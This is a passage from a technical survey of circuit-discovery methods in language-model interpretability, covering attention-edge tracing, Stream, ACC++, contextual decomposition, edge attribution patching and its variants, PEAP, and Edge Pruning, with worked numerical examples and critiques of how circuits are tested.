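| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

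The selected edges are few and clearly more important than random ones. On a 15-token prompt, 195 edges would be about 1% of the token edges in GPT-2 Small. But the evidence comes from a knockout test, which doesn't show that the selected edges are sufficient. Manvi and Tajreen found that early-layer edges alone accounted for most of the damage on induction, as one would expect if later edges depend on earlier ones. They claim only that the selected edges include enough of a working path that knocking them out impairs the model's performance. These edges usually included some well-known induction heads but only occasionally included others.

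The random comparison is also too easy to beat. Most randomly chosen edges have small weights, and masking an edge whose weight is 0.01 does little damage wherever it leads. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that their selected edges carry far more attention than the random sets and that this explains part of the gap, but they have not measured how much. A fairer control would use random edges with the same total attention weight as the selected ones.

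The other experiments weaken the case for including the value vector. Weight times value length ranked the edges only slightly better than weight alone, and either score would have supported the main result. Excluding the first token may already remove the most misleading large weights. The number of edges mattered more than the choice of score. Taking only five at each step gave unreliable results, while ten or more worked.

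### Stream and long prompts

These methods are difficult to use on long prompts because the number of token edges grows quadratically with prompt length. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100,000-token prompt, where one head's attention pattern contains 10 billion weights and takes up 20 GB at two bytes per weight. The paper gives 3.84 TB as the memory needed to store every pattern in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers with 8 heads each, but its own figures give 34 × 8 × 20 GB = 5.44 TB. Either amount is far beyond the memory of a single graphics card.

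Stream, which they revised in February 2026, avoids calculating most of these weights. It adapts an existing technique for faster attention and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, unlike methods that train a model to attend sparsely. It divides the prompt into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and looks for the $k$ earlier blocks that each block most needs to read from:

1. Divide the earlier blocks into $k$ equal ranges.
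2. Split each range in half, giving $2k$ halves.
3. Score each half by the largest match between any query in the reading block and any key in the first permitted block of that half.
4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores, and repeat from step 2 until each contains a single block.

With 1,024 earlier blocks and $k = 4$, the search starts with four ranges of 256 blocks. It needs eight rounds of eight comparisons, or 64 in total, instead of 1,024. But it scores each half of a range by its first block, so if that block scores poorly, the search also discards any important block further along in that half. Stream also ranks blocks by the match between queries and keys, which determines the attention weight. Like raw attention, this ranking has the weakness of ignoring the value vectors.

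Stream repeats this for every head and applies the resulting masks to the model, except in the first three layers, where pruning does too much damage. A binary search then finds the smallest $k$ for which the model still generates the same two tokens. This takes about $\log_2 k$ passes, so Stream needs only one pass if the researcher already knows the right $k$.

Rosser and colleagues tested Stream on reasoning traces, the long written working that a model produces before its answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Stream pruned 97% to 99% of the attention links at lengths of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. They also used a retrieval task, in which Gemma 3 1B had to find a short piece of information hidden in a long text. Stream pruned 90% to 96% of the links in this task, at lengths of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

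Rosser and colleagues say they make no causal claims for Stream. But checking the output with all the other links masked is a kind of kept-only test for the pruned layers, so it is more relevant to sufficiency than the routing-graph knockout. It is a very weak test, though, because the two tokens it checks may only finish a word or a common phrase, and predicting them may require little of the preceding text. A mask that preserves them could still remove links that the model needs for the next step of its reasoning. In their check, a model that matched two tokens typically went on to reproduce the whole output. This supports checking only two tokens in the cases they examined, but testing the whole answer directly would be more convincing, especially on long reasoning traces.

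Retrieval also became less reliable when the hidden information was near the end of a long text, with failures above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to using the same $k$ at every position. If $k = 6$, the tenth block can read from six of its ten available blocks, but the three-hundredth can read from only six of 300. They suggest letting $k$ vary with position. The level of pruning at which the failures begin is unclear, because they describe a larger sparsity setting as more pruning, but their formula keeps more blocks as the setting increases.

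On one 1,000-token prompt, retrieval succeeded with $k = 6$ and failed with $k = 3$. Rosser and colleagues subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger to find those that made retrieval succeed. The information seemed to travel by two routes, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and the other through the last few blocks. But the links left after subtraction can include many that did not matter, because raising $k$ adds links for every head and every block. The circuit is also fairly dense, because $k = 6$ keeps 177 of the 528 permitted pairs in each pruned head, about a third, when there are 32 blocks.

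### Tracing what steers attention

A token edge shows where a head reads from but not which earlier heads caused it to read there. Franco and Crovella trace these causes from the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate pairs of directions, so that the attention score before the softmax becomes a sum:

$$x_i^{\top}\Omega\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_j).$$

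Here $\Omega$ is the combined matrix, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are a pair of directions, and $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. A head in GPT-2 Small has up to 64 such terms, but a few usually account for most of the score. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. For example, if the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −2, Franco and Crovella would discard the last four, which add up to zero, and keep 9 and 6. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote in the remaining directions and keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total. They repeat the process from those heads.

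On 256 IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella's trace recovered many of the known connections. When they kept only the most frequent edges, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. Removing the traced signal from individual edges usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually made the model better. Both interventions were tiny and left the affected state almost identical in direction. This is good evidence that the signals matter, but Franco and Crovella don't claim to find minimal circuits. Their trace also starts from three copying heads that earlier work had identified, and it leaves out MLPs.

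*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents their successor method, ACC++, which uses the actual attention weight after the softmax. It removes the most influential signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become the edges of the circuit. The circuits are typically two to ten times smaller than those from a 2025 version of the method. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154.

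Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can reveal differences that an average over prompts would hide. GPT-2 Small's IOI circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automatic system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, copying head 9.9 received different signals. A single circuit for the whole task can therefore combine two ways of finding the name. However, ACC++ judges a circuit by whether its signals explain the attention weights, not by whether the circuit can produce the answer. Removing signals until a head stops attending also tests necessity, so a circuit could explain every traced attention weight and still fail a test that keeps only the circuit.

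### Contextual decomposition

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the influence of one head through the rest of the model. The method splits the head's output into its average over reference prompts, which is labelled "irrelevant", and its deviation from that average, which is labelled "relevant". Fixed rules carry both parts through each later calculation, and the two always add up to the model's true value. When a calculation multiplies two quantities, only the product of their relevant parts counts as relevant. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 consists of a relevant 0.2 and an irrelevant 0.3, and a value of 10 consists of a relevant 4 and an irrelevant 6, their product is 5, of which 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 is relevant and 4.2 is irrelevant.

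This division is a convention, and it can understate the effect of a head that works by redirecting attention. Suppose a head acts only at the final "to" and makes a later head attend less to "John". The value at "John" then has no relevant part, so the rules treat the change in what the later head copies from "John" as irrelevant, even though it may determine the answer.

The search scores each earlier head by the size of its relevant part at the output or at heads already in the circuit. It adds the highest-scoring heads, removes unnecessary ones and repeats from the heads it has added. The circuit consists of heads, or heads at particular positions, rather than edges. The method needs reference averages and a separate calculation for each head, so it strictly uses more than one forward pass, but it needs no gradients.

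The method recovered the hand-found heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97 across IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. It was especially good at finding heads that work against the right answer, because its score measures the size of an effect regardless of direction. Hsu and colleagues also tested the circuits alone by replacing the outputs of all other heads. With enough heads, the circuits fully recovered the original model's task score. Their best circuits used 0.4% of the available units for IOI, 5.5% for Greater-Than and 31.3% for Docstring. The IOI figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because it counts each head separately at every position while they count whole heads.

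This is better evidence of sufficiency than most other single-pass methods have, but it applies only to attention heads, because the MLPs stay intact, and only to the average task score. The hand-found circuits were more faithful than automatically selected circuits of the same size, so the method's ranking of heads could be improved.

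## How do gradient scores replace removing edges one by one?

Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, estimates each edge's effect with less compute than ACDC's repeated runs. One backward pass computes how sensitive the output is to a small change anywhere in the model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these sensitivities to score every edge between components at once, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP).

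### Edge attribution patching

Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z_u'$ its output on the corrupted one. Interchange ablation of this edge changes the input of $v$ by $z_u' - z_u$. If $M$ is the score of interest, such as the logit difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$M(\text{edge corrupted}) - M(\text{clean}) \approx (z_u' - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v M,$$

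where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. EAP averages this product over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by its absolute value and keeps the top $k$.

Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, give all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For GPT-2 Small, there are 157 differences (one each for the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs) and 445 gradients (for the heads' query, key and value inputs, the MLPs and the final output). The score of each of the 32,491 edges between components is the product of one difference and one gradient, so scoring more edges requires no more runs of the model.

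The estimate is good when $M$ changes at a steady rate between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a head at the final "to" divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and let $s$ be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the softmax. The weight on "Mary" is then $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If reading "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference and reading "John" adds nothing, $M = 4\sigma(s)$. The table compares two invented edges into the head's query, each of which raises $s$ on the clean prompt:

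| | Moderate attention | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, clean → corrupted | 0.5 → −0.5 | 8 → −2 |
| Weight on "Mary" | 0.62 → 0.38 | 0.9997 → 0.12 |
| True change in $M$ | −0.98 | −3.52 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0.94 | 0.0013 |
| EAP estimate | −0.94 | −0.013 |

The second edge matters more than three times as much as the first, but EAP gives it a score 70 times smaller. The softmax is saturated, so a small change in $s$ has almost no effect, although a large change would redirect the head's attention.

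EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the true effects of corrupting each edge and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with scores roughly twice as large as the true effects. For the edges with the worst errors, the logit difference changed quickly at first as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, then levelled off. Still, EAP's ranking recovered hand-found circuits about as well as ACDC did, and running ACDC on the edges EAP kept improved the result.

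EAP cannot use KL divergence, the measure Conmy and colleagues recommend. On the clean prompt, the divergence from the full model is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero.

### Averaging the gradient with EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address both problems by averaging the gradient along a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They borrow this idea from integrated gradients, an older method for scoring a network's inputs, and call the result EAP-IG. With $z$ and $z'$ now standing for the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

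$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big).$$

The model runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts, the last of which is the clean prompt. KL divergence has a usable gradient at most of these blends because they differ from the clean prompt.

In the saturated example, suppose $s$ rises evenly from −2 to 8 as the blend moves from corrupted to clean. The true change is −3.52, and the estimates are:

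| Method | Values of $s$ at which it takes gradients | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 8 | −0.013 |
| Average of the clean and corrupted gradients | −2, 8 | −2.11 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3.00 |
| EAP-IG, five midpoints | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | −3.57 |

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint version. It takes no more computation, and its approximation error shrinks with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

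In real models, an edge's EAP-IG score need not equal its true effect, even with infinitely many steps, because blending the prompts changes every activation at once, while the ablation that EAP-IG is meant to estimate changes one edge and leaves the others clean. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's total error in GPT-2 Small was not consistently lower than EAP's. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, above 0.8 on all six of their tasks, but EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking. EAP-IG ranked edges more accurately only among roughly the top 50, which matter most in a small circuit.

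The benefit is clearer in tests that keep only the circuit's edges. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the model's score that the circuit recovers, counting the score on the corrupted prompt as zero. On Greater-Than, small EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP circuits of the same size. On naming the country of a given capital, the difference was at least 0.2. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, because they left out the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP. On IOI, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from the true effects of single edges exceeded 0.8.

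Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, although three gave similar results. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so most of the benefit may come from using gradients from more than the clean prompt. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again matched or beat EAP. Testing the circuits, rather than scoring the edges, was the slowest part of that experiment.

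### Correcting the estimates

Work from 2026 has tried to reduce the errors directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a component whose activation changes by $\delta$, this gives

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to that activation. The extra term takes one more backward pass. Its size relative to the first term also serves as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

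On the saturated edge, the second term is more useful as a warning than as a correction. It is five times the size of the first term, compared with 0.12 times for the moderate edge, but adding it only moves the estimate from −0.013 to −0.08. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. Five steps give −3.80 in the example. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error in attribution patching by up to 82%.

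Earlier fixes fell short because they were based on the curvature of the component being patched, whereas the error depends on how the rest of the network responds. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

Another approach measures a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the other scores. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method measures a sample exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to check the largest scores. A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts. On a fact-completion task,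 corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

Gradient scores can also be computed without corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., November 2026) proposes ranking heads and MLP weight matrices by the gradients of their weights. The method averages these gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that the prompts share. A head or matrix ranks highly if it accounts for much of those shared directions and its layer's gradients point the same way from prompt to prompt. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those of the EAP family. But the test corrupts the top-ranked parts and leaves the rest clean, so it is a knockout test rather than a test of sufficiency.

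### From a ranking to a circuit

The $k$ highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit. In this invented graph, two heads each link the embedding to the output:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Head A → output | 5 |
| Embedding → head B | 4 |
| Embedding → head A | 1 |
| Head B → output | 0.5 |

Keeping only the top two edges leaves head A with no input and head B with no output, so neither head can carry clean information to the answer. Pruning these dead ends leaves an empty circuit. This happened to EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement at 100 and 200 edges.

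Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backward from the output. At each step, they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. In the example, this selects head A's link to the output and then the embedding's link to head A, which completes a path. Every component in the circuit then has a route to the output, although some may still lack inputs and need pruning. The procedure can miss a strong edge if it has to add a weak one first. In the example, it would leave out the embedding's link to head B until the budget reached four edges.

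Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced this greedy selection with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set with the highest total score for a given number of edges. The totals were much higher, but the circuits were not much more faithful. They also tried reserving a share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, because ranking by absolute score can select too many harmful ones. Together, the two changes brought circuits 1% to 5% closer to the full model in four of six task-model combinations and made them worse in the other two.

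Nikankin and colleagues attribute the small gain to inaccurate scores, and the scores are certainly noisy. On IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges switched between helpful and harmful across ten resamplings of the prompts. But maximising the total score is also a questionable goal, because it assumes that each edge contributes a fixed amount.

That assumption can fail even if each edge's score is exact, as with the two heads in the OR gate. In the saturated example, suppose two edges each raise $s$ by 5. Removing either one lowers $s$ from 8 to 3 and reduces the logit difference by 0.19. Removing both lowers $s$ to −2 and reduces the logit difference by 3.52, more than nine times the sum of the separate effects.

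For a set of edges $S$, with $g_i$ the gradient for edge $i$, the second-order expansion shows what single scores leave out:

$$\Delta M(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i^{\top}\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

EAP estimates the first sum, and Zhang and Wang's correction supplies the second. The third sum describes how pairs of edges interact, and GPT-2 Small has about 528 million such pairs. Zhang and Wang's method leaves out these interactions, as does any method that ranks edges individually.

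Agreement with a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness either, because a few missing edges can disable a circuit that has nearly all the right parts. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was zero. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%.

### Scoring token edges with PEAP

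EAP and EAP-IG normally add up each edge's scores over all token positions, as Li and Subramani do in their experiments. Haklay and colleagues found that this lets positive and negative scores cancel. It can also exaggerate an edge's importance. For example, an edge that scores 0.3 at each of ten positions totals 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at a single decisive position. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of by the total size of their scores, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.6% between different samples of prompts.

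Pooled scores also cannot identify token edges. Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores component edges separately at each position and adds three links for every token edge, one each for the value, key and query. For a head at position $i$ that reads from position $j$:

- The value link replaces $v_j$ with its corrupted version and keeps the attention weights fixed.
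- The key link replaces $k_j$ in the match $q_i \cdot k_j$ and recalculates the softmax.
- The query link replaces $q_i$ in that same match only, leaving its matches with other positions unchanged, and recalculates the softmax.

Each replacement gives a new head output $z_i^*$, and the score is

$$(z_i^* - z_i)^{\top} \nabla_{z_i} M.$$

Suppose a head at "to" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and their values contribute 2 and −2 to the logit difference. The head's total contribution is 1.2. The corrupted versions are invented too:

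| Link from "Mary" | Effect of the replacement | Head's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Mary" now contributes 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Key | Weights become 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Query | Weights become 0.2 and 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

The separate scores show whether a token edge matters for the information it carries or for how it directs attention. PEAP recalculates the softmax for key and query links, so saturation inside the head doesn't give important links low scores. Saturation can still lower the score of the component that produced the query, because PEAP scores links within a position using the ordinary EAP formula and the clean prompt's gradient.

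For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has 487,365 component edges, counting each position's copy separately, plus 51,840 attention links. PEAP builds a circuit from these with the greedy method, starting from the output at the last position and following links to earlier positions. It then removes everything with no path from an embedding.

To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use schemas, the divisions into spans with fixed roles described earlier. The score of a link between two spans is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over prompts, so opposite scores can still cancel within a span. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, they convert each selected link back into all the corresponding links between tokens. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so they analysed IOI prompts separately according to which name came first.

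Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas. This worked better when they marked the tokens that most influenced the studied model, again using gradients. On Greater-Than, Claude's schema without these marks put all four digits of the first year in one span. With the marks, Claude separated the last two digits, which determine the answer, as the human-written schema did. The process was not fully reliable. For one set of IOI prompts, the share of valid divisions ranged from 48% to 92% across three runs, and they used the best run.

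The main result is a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. On Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues report that PEAP needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than pooled EAP for similar faithfulness. Circuits built with schemas also matched the full model's top prediction at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama. Some of the reduction is automatic, because a pooled circuit must keep an edge at all 12 positions of a Greater-Than prompt even if only one matters. But the smaller circuit also helps explain the computation, since it specifies where each step happens.

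The gender-bias test also shows that a smaller circuit can behave differently from the model. Haklay and colleagues used prompts where Llama had to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to, and selected cases where it gave the stereotyped, wrong answer. At some small sizes, the circuits often gave the correct profession, but the biased answer returned as the circuits grew.

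## How are masks over edges learned?

Learned masks adjust all the edges together, whereas gradient scores treat each edge's contribution as fixed and ACDC never restores an edge after removing it. The best-known method is Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024). It gives each edge between components a value between 0 and 1, trains these values by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end.

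### Mixing clean and corrupted activations

Edge Pruning keeps all the earlier outputs separate instead of adding them into one residual stream, which lets each part $i$ assemble its own input:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\Big).$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of an earlier part $j$ in the current run, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output when the full model runs on the corrupted prompt. A mask value $z_{ji}$ of 1 leaves the edge clean, and a value of 0 gives an interchange ablation, which replaces $y_j$ with $\tilde{y}_j$. A value of 0.3 passes on 30% of $y_j$ and 70% of $\tilde{y}_j$.

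Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for keeping too many edges. The effect of one mask value on the divergence is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_{ji}} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^{\top}\, \nabla_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to the input of part $i$. Apart from its sign, this is the same kind of product that EAP uses as an edge's score. EAP computes it with every edge intact. Mask training recomputes it at every step, in a model where many other edges are already partly or wholly cut.

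### Drawing a mask value

The number of edges in a circuit changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. A standard solution, described in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) for masks over input tokens, is to make the masks random and optimise the average result. Li and Janson mention that directly optimised mask values can get stuck between 0 and 1, and randomness also helps with this.

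Edge Pruning draws its masks from the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma had developed for shrinking neural networks. Each edge has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. At each training step, the method draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

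Suppose $\log\alpha = 1$ and the draw is $u = 0.3$. Then $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, and multiplying this by two-thirds and adding $\log\alpha$ gives 0.44. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps this to $s = 0.61$, and stretching $s$ gives $z = 0.63$. With $u = 0.9$, $s$ is 0.92 and the stretched value is 1.006, which the formula clips to 1.

The stretching makes values of exactly 0 and 1 common once $\log\alpha$ is far from zero:

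| $\log\alpha$ | Draws of exactly 0 | Draws in between | Draws of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 91.7% | 8.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 88.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

Li and Janson propose a different way of drawing masks, called uniform gradient sampling. For each edge, it estimates the probability $\theta$ that the edge belongs in the circuit. If $\theta = 0.8$, the mask is 1 in 72% of draws, 0 in 12% and a random value in between in the remaining 16%. Only the in-between draws contribute to the gradient of the divergence. On IOI with interchange ablation, the method found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220, which has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence. Uniform gradient sampling also did better than hard concrete masks on both tasks tested. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to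 RASP* (2026) combines this sampling with optimal ablation, learning the masks and the replacement vectors together, to simplify a transformer before translating it into a readable program.

### Reaching a target size

Edge Pruning controls the circuit's size with a Lagrangian term, a penalty whose strength changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

In this formula, $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target. For example, with $t = 0.95$, $s = 0.90$, $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the penalty is 0.125. Gradient descent on the masks reduces the total loss, while gradient ascent on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increases it. As long as the circuit is too dense, $t - s$ is positive and $\lambda_1$ keeps growing, which increases the pressure to remove edges. Without the linear term, this pressure would fade as $s$ approached $t$, and the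 circuit's sparsity could lag behind the rising target.

In the GPT-2 Small experiments, the target sparsity, meaning the fraction of edges to leave out, rises steadily for 2,500 of the 3,000 training steps. Its final value can exceed 1, which no circuit can reach. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so setting it this high pushes them towards higher sparsity.

Bhaskar and colleagues first tried this with edge masks alone and found it hard to reach high sparsity, so they also gave each component $j$ a node mask $n_j$. The edge from $j$ to $i$ has the combined value $z_{ji}\,n_j$, which is zero if either mask is zero. This makes it much easier to remove a component that contributes nothing. For example, a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing component edges, which training would have to close separately if it used only edge masks. A single node mask can close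 them all together.

After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. It takes the average mask value as the share of masks to keep open, then searches for the threshold that produces this share, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing another threshold gives a circuit of any desired size without retraining.

### What training the masks together can capture

Joint training can handle redundancy like that in the OR gate from the ACDC section, where an MLP outputs 1 if either of two heads sends it a 1. EAP scores both edges zero. A learned mask can close one of them without raising the divergence, but closing both raises it to 0.37, so training favors keeping one open.

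The OR gate also shows why random masks are useful. With both masks fixed at 0.5, the MLP receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and gives the correct output, so training has no pressure to choose between the heads. If each edge is instead randomly open or closed with equal probability, both are closed in a quarter of the runs, and the average divergence is 0.09. Keeping one edge open and the other closed uses the same average number of edges and has no divergence, so training favours it. Which edge stays open depends on the starting values and the random draws.

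Joint training has two further advantages over ACDC. A mask that has nearly closed can reopen if later changes make the edge useful. The loss also includes the circuit's total divergence, whereas ACDC's threshold applies to each removal separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues found some evidence in GPT-2 Small that a search that tests each edge alone in the full model can discard edges that affect the circuit. They removed individual edges from four of their circuits and compared the damage with that from removing the same edges from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. But some edges had no effect on the full model and a small effect on the circuit, possibly because the full model had backups that the circuit lacked.

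### What can go wrong

Gradient descent can settle on a circuit that small changes cannot improve, even if a better one exists, or fail to settle on a good one at all. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes mask learning as potentially computationally intensive and unstable, and attributes the instability to the extra sparsity term and the approximations needed to compute gradients. It instead uses masks whose values always sum to a chosen number $k$, which fixes the circuit's size.

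Rounding masks can break a circuit that worked during training. In the saturated attention example from the EAP section, corrupting an edge moves the attention score $s$ from 8 to −2. A mask of 0.4 leaves the score at 2, which preserves 88% of the logit difference. Rounding that mask down to 0 lowers the score to −2, which preserves 12%. Bhaskar and colleagues measure faithfulness after rounding, so their results include any loss this causes.

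Memory is the main practical limit. For a 64-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, the residual stream at one depth takes 0.2 MB at four bytes per number. Keeping the outputs of all 157 sources separate takes 31 MB, not counting the corrupted run or the values stored for the backward pass.

The masks can also overfit. An IOI run trains more than 32,000 mask values on as few as 200 prompts, so it could find edges that happen to work only for those prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested their IOI circuits on 36,084 other prompts, whereas earlier work had usually tested circuits on the prompts used to find them. The test prompts still come from the same 30 templates, so this does not test how the circuits handle different wording. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which uses Edge Pruning as a baseline, trains it on 13,000 examples with three random seeds.

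A mask can pass a kept-only test because the particular values it learned happen to help. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from a method that masks small pieces of a model's weights. The model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of attention pieces in layer 1 at one position reduces this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. But in the masked model, removing them leaves the probability at about 1.000. When the mask values are chosen adversarially, to make the prediction as bad as possible, the probability falls to 0.021. Edge Pruning has no adversarial check, so its circuits could omit edges that the full model needs.

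### Two compiled programs and a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on the two Tracr programs that Conmy and colleagues had used. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but ACDC had also done this, so the result is more a basic check than evidence of an advantage. The list-reversal model required some tuning, because the sparsity penalty was easily too weak or too strong until they increased the number of training steps to 6,000. It would be harder to tell which settings were right if the circuit were unknown.

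On ordinary tasks in GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning matched or beat ACDC and EAP, with the clearest gains on the more varied prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They looked for one circuit when the prompt gave an instruction and another when it gave three solved examples.

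| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agrees with model, instruction | Agrees with model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

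Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 2.75 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own type of prompt. But each gives a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten. Some of these differences cancel out in the accuracy score, because a prompt that only the circuit gets right offsets one that only the model gets right. The task also has only two possible answers. If guessing scores 50%, the 653 shared edges recover about 70% of the model's advantage over guessing with the instruction and 46% with the examples.

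Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model handles both types of prompt with largely the same mechanism. The two circuits overlap far more than expected by chance, since random circuits of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average. But random circuits are a weak comparison, because any two circuits for the same model may share general-purpose edges. The shared edges also make up only 35% of the edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. In GPT-2 Small, rerunning Edge Pruning on the same task with a different seed usually gave 50% to 70% by this measure. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report reruns for CodeLlama, so it is unclear how much the circuits differ because of the prompts and how much because of variation between runs.

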